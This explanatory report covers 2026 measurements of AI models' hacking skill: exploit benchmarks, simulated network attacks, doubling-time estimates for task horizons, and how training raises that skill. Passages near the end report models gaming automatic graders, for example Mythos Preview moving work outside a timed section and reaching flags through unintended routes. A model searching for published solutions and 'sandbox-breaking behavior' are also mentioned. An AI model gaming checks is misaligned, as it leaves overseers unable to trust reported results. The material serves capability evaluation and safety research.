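Anthropic released its next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. One of the company's tests gives a model crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 groups. The model has to identify which crashes are useful and turn one into an exploit that reads a secret. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that normally confines a successful attack. Opus 5, a cheaper general-purpose model, built working exploits in 131 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 245 for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Because Mythos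 5.1 failed only five trials, this test will be of little use for measuring the next release.

Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, the version that Anthropic sells to everyone, but different safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a hacking request, they usually pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The filters triggered so consistently in Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A customer who moved to Fable 5.1 therefore got roughly Opus 4.8's skill at most kinds of hacking.

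OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and invent attacks that use them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic had just placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers because it had not seen the model develop novel attack methods. The companies define their levels differently, so these labels can't show which model is better at hacking.

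ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with the usual defences on. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed it, and can earn up to 16 points for each flaw. The test replays each exploit with the program's memory arranged differently, so a model can't succeed by hard-coding a memory address. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 points, or 12.6 when the scaffold prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. It gained full control in 222 of 410 runs.

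OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a score of 100%. The security company Penligent, which reproduces OpenAI's results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%. Mythos 5.1's 12.6 points would be a similar 79%, but Anthropic used the standard scaffold from the test's creators and warns that scores from other setups may not be comparable. The comparison between OpenAI's two models is therefore safer.

GPT-6 Astra still has room to improve despite its perfect score. It scored 39.0% on an internal version of ExploitBench that OpenAI made with flaws from June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The model may also have learned something about the older ones in training, since people had been discussing some of them in public for years.

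GPT-6 Astra also made large gains in Irregular's tests of whole attacks, where it more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on CyScenarioBench. In FrontierCyber, which requires a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as elite.

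Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human difficulty ratings are poor predictors of how well these models will do. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 of Irregular's simpler tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20. GPT-6 Astra is very unlikely to be worse at simple hacking. When models score this close to the maximum, bad luck on one or two tasks can reverse their order.

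In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, so Mythos 5.2 missed a little over half as many as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 still passes blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, but in early use its filters blocked about 60% fewer such requests than Fable 5.1's did.

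OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which it built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy contains no route that its designers put there for the attacker to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design had passed a review.

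GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The difference between Sol and the two Astra models is too large to be luck, unlike the 3 out of 10 on the earlier range.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The comparison between the models is still fair if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, but the result is weaker evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-secured company. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not simply have repeated the attack.

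Zero Energy measures the difference in hacking skill between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but not between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because both Astra models completed every run the equipment allowed them to finish. Scores on AISI's hardest range were already at the maximum on the day AISI published the first results.

The table compares models on the same test. The second-to-last row compares two Anthropic model lines, not a release with its direct predecessor.

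| Model | Released | Test | Score | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 15 known flaws, with descriptions | 87% | GPT-3.5: 0% | Fang and colleagues |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Cybench, ten attempts | 76.5% | Sonnet 3.7: 35.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | 76% | GPT-5: 27% | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | Opus 4.6: 0 of 10 | AISI |
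| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | AISI's expert tasks | 71.4% | GPT-5.4: 52.4% | The Decoder |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 36.7% | Mythos Preview: 29.2% | Epoch AI |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Firefox 147 exploits | 98.0% | Mythos 5: 88.4% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | CyScenarioBench | 59% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ExploitBench | 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% | Penligent |
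| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | ExploitGym | 42.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3% | Penligent |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Rediscovering published flaws | 89.6% | Opus 5.5: 81.3% | Pogorelec |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed | EconoTimes |

The ExploitGym scores look low partly because many of the software flaws it includes can't be exploited. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of them would let an attacker gain control with the standard defences off. If that also holds for the version OpenAI used, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% is about two-thirds of the highest possible score.

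### Did Mythos Preview get better at finding flaws?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large improvement in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

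It found a clear jump in the ability to build exploits. On about fifteen tests combined, most of which involve exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview scored well above both GPT-5.5 and the earlier trend. Some sceptics had used results from an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had relied on tests where scores were already near the maximum.

CyberGym illustrates the ceiling problem. It contains 1,507 old flaws, and a model has to use each described flaw to crash a program. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make it very clear that a crash from a different flaw won't count. A better model can't score much higher on a test like this, and Anthropic had dropped CyberGym by September.

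Epoch AI was much less sure about skill at finding flaws. It knew of no public test of this skill that was still hard enough to show further improvement, so it looked at how many flaws organisations were reporting. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that the monthly total had reached about 1,300 by June, roughly 3.5 times the record before Mythos.

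The increase is enormous, but it doesn't measure only the model's skill. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. People were suddenly spending far more to look for flaws, and would probably have found many more even with an older model.

Suppose an older model finds one serious flaw for every $5,000 spent and a newer one finds one for every $4,000. If spending rises from $1 million to $5 million a month when the newer model arrives, the number of flaws found each month rises from 200 to 1,250. That is more than a sixfold increase, although the newer model finds only 25% more flaws per dollar. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of spending would require testing both models on the same code with the same budget. The reports from Glasswing members don't include such a comparison. Palo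 Alto Networks, for instance, said that the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was referring to several companies' models and did not give a score for their predecessors.

The security startup AISLE offered evidence that older or smaller models might have found some of the same flaws. It tested models on several flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview, and reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise them. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, where the model also has to decide where to look and avoid hundreds of false alarms. AISLE's result would matter more if a program could cheaply split a large project into pieces and have a small model inspect each one. Defenders could inspect the pieces in parallel,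 as Epoch AI notes, but they would still have to deal with the false alarms.

The other main piece of evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its code is among the most heavily inspected in the world, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

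Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl may also have had so few flaws left that an excellent model and a fairly good one would both find almost nothing. The curl result is decent evidence that Mythos Preview can't find serious flaws everywhere it looks, but weak evidence about how it compares with older models on ordinary software, which has had much less inspection.

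Mythos Preview could also save security teams a great deal of time, even if it finds no more real flaws than its predecessors. Someone has to check every flaw that an AI reports, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that the model raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

Anthropic's later tests show a similar split between the two skills. In one test, the model gets one of about 830 starting points in 228 fully patched open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. The three models found at least a crash at nearly the same rate (78.7% of trials for Mythos 5.1, 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5). But Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5, according to Anthropic.

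The finding scores may be flat because of how the test works. A single crash counts as finding a flaw, so a model that discovers ten subtle flaws in a program scores no higher on finding than one that discovers a single obvious flaw. Some of the remaining programs may also have nothing left to find. Finding hasn't necessarily stopped improving, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was better at it than Opus 4.8.

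These results are almost the reverse of those from 2024, when GPT-4 could exploit most flaws that someone described to it but rarely could without the description. The reversal is partly due to a difference in targets. Exploiting many website flaws takes little more than the right request, while gaining control through a memory flaw takes many careful steps. Leading models now find some flaw in most programs they are given time to search, but in Anthropic's test they still fail to take full control of about 98% of them.

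Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has used successive Claude models to search its code. Pogorelec reports that Brian Grinstead, an engineer there, said each round had left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. If the two searches had similar budgets, this would be good evidence that models are still quickly getting better at finding flaws, because the newer model had the harder job. But Mozilla may have spent more on the second search or searched different code. Anthropic's test on published flaws avoids that problem by giving Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same 1,829 targets, but some of those flaws may have appeared in the models' training data, and the test doesn't include Mythos 5.1 or any model from before April.

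## How fast is the skill doubling, and how far can the figure be trusted?

Most estimates made before spring 2026 found that AI hacking skill had doubled about every five or six months since 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend, but they scored so close to the maximum on the main test that nobody can say exactly how far above. The evidence that the skill doubles within months is good, but the evidence for any particular number of months is much weaker.

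### How to calculate a doubling time

The doubling refers to a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software engineering, and other researchers have applied it to hacking.

Evaluators first find out how long each task takes a human expert. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of hacking puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks under the same conditions. At AISI, each model gets a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task.

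The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results, because models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here β is the task's difficulty, θ is the model's ability on the same scale, and a controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. METR's idea was to measure difficulty by the logarithm of the time a human takes, so that going from one minute to two adds as much difficulty as going from one hour to two.

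When β equals θ, the formula gives a probability of one half. The task length at that point is the 50% horizon, h₅₀. With logarithms to base 2, the horizon for any other probability p is:

hₚ = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/a)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and *a* is 0.7, its 80% horizon is about 16 minutes and its 95% horizon is about 3.5 minutes. An attacker who can tolerate failing half the time can therefore use the model for much longer tasks than one who gets a single chance.

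Finally, the researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. If a is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was the same for both.

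In two estimates made only three months apart, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months and at 4.7 months. It put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works on them. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of about 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes and about nine hours.

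### The estimates so far

Peters, a software engineer who paid for the work personally, published the earliest of these estimates in July 2025. The study used 552 tasks from five collections. They ranged from terminal commands that take an expert about a second to a competition puzzle that took the fastest team 25 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months, and the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

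Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

AISI first estimated the doubling time in November 2025, at 8 months. In February 2026, it calculated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models (which write out long chains of working before they answer) appeared.

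| Source | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 552 hacking and terminal tasks | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI | Hacking puzzles | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking puzzles | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 291 hacking tasks | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months |
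| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 291 hacking tasks | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

Peters and Lyptus both started with GPT-2, a 2019 model, but Peters's doubling time is about half of Lyptus's long-run figure. Most of the difference probably comes from the oldest models. Projecting Peters's trend back from six minutes in June 2025, at one doubling every five months, gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any task in the study. Lyptus gave GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds, so its trend line starts much higher and doesn't have to rise as steeply.

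GPT-2 could do almost nothing a hacker would want, so its place on the chart hardly matters today. Peters didn't run it on the capture-the-flag puzzles and assumed it would fail them all. The estimates since 2024 are more useful. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months and AISI's of 4.7 months are fairly close, considering that the two organisations used different tasks and success rates.

The studies agree much less about the horizons themselves. The best models Peters tested had a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, and the best Lyptus tested had a horizon of three hours early the next year. At one doubling every five months, that increase should have taken about two years. For the 40 Cybench puzzles, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one in competition, and those teams are among the fastest in the world. Peters also used these times to estimate how long the other capture-the-flag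 puzzles would take. An ordinary professional would take longer, so the same puzzle would count as a longer task. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between its six minutes and the hour or so that METR had found for software.

This kind of error need not affect the doubling time. If every human time is too short by a factor of three, so is every horizon, and the slope of the line stays the same. The doubling time is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that a particular model can do 16 minutes or three hours of expert work.

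### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, from June 2026, combines about fifteen tests into one index of hacking skill and doesn't require timing human experts. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the index scores since early 2025 and measured how far above it each new model scored. Mythos Preview scored as well as the line predicted for a model released seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

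The two intervals overlap, so the index is better evidence that both models beat the trend than that Mythos Preview beat it by more than the other model did. If the seven-month lead carried over to time horizons that double every 4.7 months, the horizon would be 2.8 times as long as expected, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.8 times.

AISI also found that both models substantially exceeded its trend, but this confirmation is only partly independent because many of the same test results contribute to more than one estimate. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's puzzles and simulated networks, as well as two sets of results that Lyptus produced. The index also includes a few tests that have little to do with breaking into systems, such as one in which models write rules for detecting attackers.

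AISI did not say whether the two models reflected a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and two data points are too few to tell. After a single jump, later models would follow a line above the old one and parallel to it, while under a faster trend the gap would keep growing.

### Growth without learning in use

Each point on AISI's chart represents a model with frozen weights working within a fixed token budget, so the slope measures differences between releases and includes no learning after release.

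AISI also keeps its scaffold simple and its token limit fixed so that results are comparable over time. This makes its trend better evidence about the models themselves than scores from tests whose tools kept improving. If a developer released a new model every four months and stayed on the 4.7-month doubling trend, each release would have a horizon about 1.8 times as long as the last.

Models that can't learn on the job have kept improving from one release to the next on tasks that take an expert many hours, although sceptics predicted they would stop before becoming dangerous. A sceptic could still fairly object to using the curve to forecast long attacks on well-defended companies. The curve is based on self-contained puzzles, where learning on the job matters least, because an agent doesn't need to remember last week's work and no defender is adapting to it.

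### When models solve the longest tasks

To find the point where a model starts to fail, testers need tasks that it fails. AISI's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

On the 4.7-month trend, a model released seven months after Sonnet 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes. Mythos Preview did far better than that on the six long tasks, even if Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the best models of its time.

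Six tasks are a small sample, however. A model that reliably solves 80% of all possible eight-hour hacking tasks, and never solves the other 20%, would still have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving six chosen at random. Solving all six makes it unlikely that a model can solve less than about 60% of such tasks, but doesn't show whether it can solve 80% or 99%. Running the same six tasks more often wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about how the model would do on tasks that AISI doesn't have.

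Once a model passes nearly every task, its results barely constrain the fitted curve, and a horizon of one day fits them about as well as a horizon of four. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says the scale of AISI's chart runs up to four days, eight times the length of the longest task. Any estimate in the upper part of that range comes from the assumed shape of the curve and could easily be too high.

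The ceiling has the opposite effect on the trend as a whole. Once every new model solves nearly every task, the line flattens even if the skill is still growing. RAND also found signs that capture-the-flag tests were approaching saturation.

AISI's token limit delays this problem. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. Longer tasks would be a better solution, but they are expensive to time, because someone would have to pay several experts to spend a week on each one, and some would fail.

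A new, harder test also lacks scores from older models. Irregular's FrontierCyber still has challenges that none of the tested models could solve, but measuring a trend requires scores from several model generations. Testers could run old models on the new test if those models were still available. Peters wanted to include GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini and Claude, but their developers had withdrawn them. Epoch AI's index partly avoids this problem by using models scored on both old and new tests to link the two.

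### How much the number moves

AISI tested whether its 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model by recalculating it with each model left out in turn. The results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Over a year, the horizon would become 7.6 times as long at the fastest of these rates and 5.3 times as long at the slowest.

This range understates how wrong the figure might be, because leaving out one old model reveals little about how the next one will perform. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, a much bigger change than leaving out any one model produced, and the next two leading models then exceeded the new trend as well. Anyone planning around the November figure would have expected growth of 2.8 times a year.

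The horizon of a single model is even less certain. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes on software tasks, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is 4.7 times the bottom, which is more than two doublings, or about ten months of progress at AISI's rate. A trend line through several models averages out some of this error, but AISI had few models to fit.

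Luck can also change how models rank. In Peters's study, the small and cheap o4-mini slightly outperformed two larger models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had attempted each task only once, and Peters thought the most likely explanation was noise. The trend line still fitted the data very well, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit), but this is less impressive given that it had only seven points, spread over almost six years in which models improved enormously. Peters and Jack Payne later set out to extend the work, and *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the single attempts among the earlier study's limitations.

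METR's results on software tasks are the best reason to think that the hacking estimates are roughly right. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from them, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR's tasks are different from the hacking tasks, so a few odd hacking puzzles can't explain why the estimates agree. But the two trends include many of the same models, and if the method exaggerates progress, it would probably do so in both.

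### Which errors hide growth and which exaggerate it

The token limit makes growth look slower than it is. All models would do better with more tokens, but AISI finds that recent ones gain disproportionately. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit was raised from two million to ten million. The simple scaffold also lowers the scores, but it would hide growth only if newer models made better use of a more elaborate scaffold than older models did.

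The token limit seems to matter less for judging which models are equally good. In July 2026, AISI matched open-weight models with older closed models on 70 of its puzzles, using the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens. The matches stayed the same with 50 million tokens and the full set of 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Leaked solutions push the estimate the other way, because a newer model has usually been trained on more of them and may reproduce an answer that its predecessor had to work out. Peters thought it nearly certain that many of the study's tasks were in the models' training data. Several times during the test, a model also searched the web for a published solution, until Peters restricted its access.

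Errors in the human times can exaggerate growth if they increase with task length. Suppose experts estimate one-minute tasks correctly but think that eight-hour tasks take 16 hours, with the error growing smoothly in between. If the measured doubling time were 4.7 months, the true one would be about 5.2. If experts underestimated the long tasks, the true doubling time would be shorter than measured. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, so it can't rule out either mistake.

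The estimate also depends on the starting date. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months begins with the arrival of reasoning models, and Lyptus's doubling time falls from 9.8 months to 5.7 when the trend line starts in 2024. Starting then makes sense because developers had found a new way to improve their models. But a period that begins with a breakthrough may show faster growth than the years after it, unless there are more breakthroughs.

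The absence of defenders is probably the largest source of exaggeration if the curve is read as a forecast of real attacks. The doubling time would not change if defenders only made every task three times as hard for every model, but a longer attack also gives them more time to notice the intruder. Suppose they have a 5% chance of catching the attacker for each hour the work would take a human. A model that never made a technical mistake would then complete only 80% of attacks lasting about 4 hours and 20 minutes (0.95^4.35 ≈ 0.8), and its 80% horizon could not grow beyond that until it became harder to detect. On AISI's tests, which have no defenders, its horizon would have no such limit.

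Because of the token limit and the ceiling, AISI's figure probably understates how fast models are improving at solving technical problems when nobody interferes. Their ability to get through a defended network could be growing much more slowly, and none of the doubling times measures that growth.

### Evidence since May 2026

AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time includes no model released after February 2026, and Epoch AI's index dates from June. Evidence from later models comes mainly from tests of whole attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", when Mythos Preview first completed the easier network. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

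This makes a single jump in April look less likely. It doesn't give a new doubling time, because AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than the earlier network. The results were also all or nothing, so they don't show whether the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models was barely enough to solve the network or far more than enough.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the best model's horizon will more than double in the time it takes to build a test like this. Designers therefore have to make the test much harder than current models can handle, without knowing how much harder it needs to be.

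Cost can still show improvement after success rates reach the maximum. Thesis9 reports that the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost is an imperfect measure of skill because it also depends on the price per token. Still, an attacker with a fixed budget could now make about two and a half times as many attempts.

Time horizons may also become harder to define. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses about Zero Energy and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its simulated networks before. A tester can time an expert on a puzzle with a known solution, but when there is no planted route, one expert might find a way in after a day and another might never find one. The tester would then have to decide what time to record.

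## What in training makes the next release a better hacker?

A new release hacks better than the last mainly because its developer has trained it on more or better text and given it more practice at tasks a computer can grade. Much of that training has nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's jump in hacking skill as a by-product of making the model better at programming and reasoning. But OpenAI has trained at least one model specifically to find software flaws.

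### Reading first, then practice

In pretraining, the model predicts each token of a huge body of text and code from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error, or loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a 50% chance, but only 0.11 at 90%.

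Learning to predict text gives a model some hacking skill, even if no one intends it. The public web is full of source code, patches, descriptions of flaws and solutions to hacking puzzles. A model can better predict the line of code that fixes a memory flaw if it can identify what was wrong with the old line. Anthropic lists the training data for Mythos Preview as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated.

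Reinforcement learning adds practice. In a simple version, the model attempts the same task several times and a checker gives each attempt a reward, r. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely:

change in weights ∝ (r − average r) × ∇ ln p(attempt)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the model more likely to repeat that attempt. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the weights don't move. Suppose a model gets 16 attempts at building an exploit. If each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 56% chance that at least one succeeds and training can reinforce it. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to less than 2%. A weak model therefore learns almost nothing from practising hard exploits, while a somewhat better one can learn a lot from the same tasks.

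Practice also takes a lot of compute for what the model learns from it. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. In December 2025 Patel argued against confident forecasts of rapid progress, citing an estimate that a gain as large as the one between GPT generations would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Hacking scores have risen very fast since then, so either the estimate was too pessimistic or much of the improvement came from something other than reinforcement learning.

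Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks benchmark gains come partly from billions of dollars spent on having experts write questions and example answers for exactly the skills developers want. If Millidge is right, a model's skill depends heavily on where its developer spends that money, and a developer could spend it on hacking.

### Why a computer can mark hacking

Memory flaws are unusually easy to check because a tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic give this as one of their reasons for concentrating on such flaws. They had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real.

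A computer can grade the later steps too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains how ExploitBench does this without a human or AI judge. For the early steps, it runs the model's input on both the flawed program and the patched one. If only the flawed program misbehaves, the input has reached the right flaw. Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. It runs each contract in a simulation and counts the dollars the model steals.

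The programs that grade these tests could also supply rewards in training, though the tests' existence doesn't mean that any developer trains on them. ExploitBench's 16 separate achievements would be particularly useful, because a model that never completes an exploit could still learn from getting further than usual.

Reinforcement learning should improve the technical parts of an attack faster than the parts that depend on people, which are much harder to mark.

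A weakness of automatic marking is that the model may satisfy the checker in an unintended way. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the flag on 226 tasks but used the intended flaw on only 157 of them. Opus 4.6 retrieved it on 36 and used the intended flaw on 15. This is a nuisance in a test but might do little harm in training, since breaking in through a different flaw is still hacking. Cheating the checker itself is a bigger problem, because a model that learned to steal flags from the marking software would get perfect scores without getting better at attacking other systems. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to speed up a piece of AI training, and it moved the work outside the part that the checker timed.

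### Skill that carries over from programming

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute its hacking skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws. The model could still have learned some security without being explicitly trained to hack. Its training data almost certainly included a lot of writing about security, and some of its programming practice may have involved repairing vulnerable code.

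A general improvement could cause a jump in exploit writing that may seem oddly sudden. Opus 4.6 had turned the Firefox flaws it had found into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

An exploit is a chain of steps, so small gains in reliability at each step compound. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole chain about 1% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the chain 54% of the time. Making the model about a fifth more reliable at each step therefore lets it complete almost 50 times as many exploits.

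Another of Anthropic's tests fits this explanation. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. The gain was much larger on the longer task of taking full control of a program, which Opus 4.6 never did and Mythos Preview did on ten fully patched targets.

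In one case, the model also appears to have done more than repeat exploits from its training data. The publicly known exploits for a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had privately discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that approach, although Lee knew of no public information about it.

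Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos is a larger model than Opus, so some of its gain should come from size and not only from better programming practice. Anthropic also credits advances by its human researchers, which it won't describe publicly. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the jump came from size, better training methods or more practice.

OpenAI's models provide some further evidence of transfer. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for programming as an agent, with "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities". The starting model was the same, so the extra training probably caused the gain. However, that training may have included security tasks, which would make the comparison weaker evidence of transfer from ordinary programming.

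### Training aimed at security

SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI did train the next model in that series, GPT-5.3-Codex, to identify software vulnerabilities. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High, the level below Critical, for hacking skill. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Security training accounts for only part of GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skill. OpenAI says the model also combines the programming performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. Anthropic credits the same kinds of general improvement for Mythos Preview's skill.

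OpenAI also offers a separate security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved defenders. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) reports that an improved version was released in June, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for finding and helping to patch flaws. Comparing it with the ordinary GPT-5.5 may not isolate the effect of specialised training, because a model for approved defenders may also refuse fewer requests, and that alone would raise its score.

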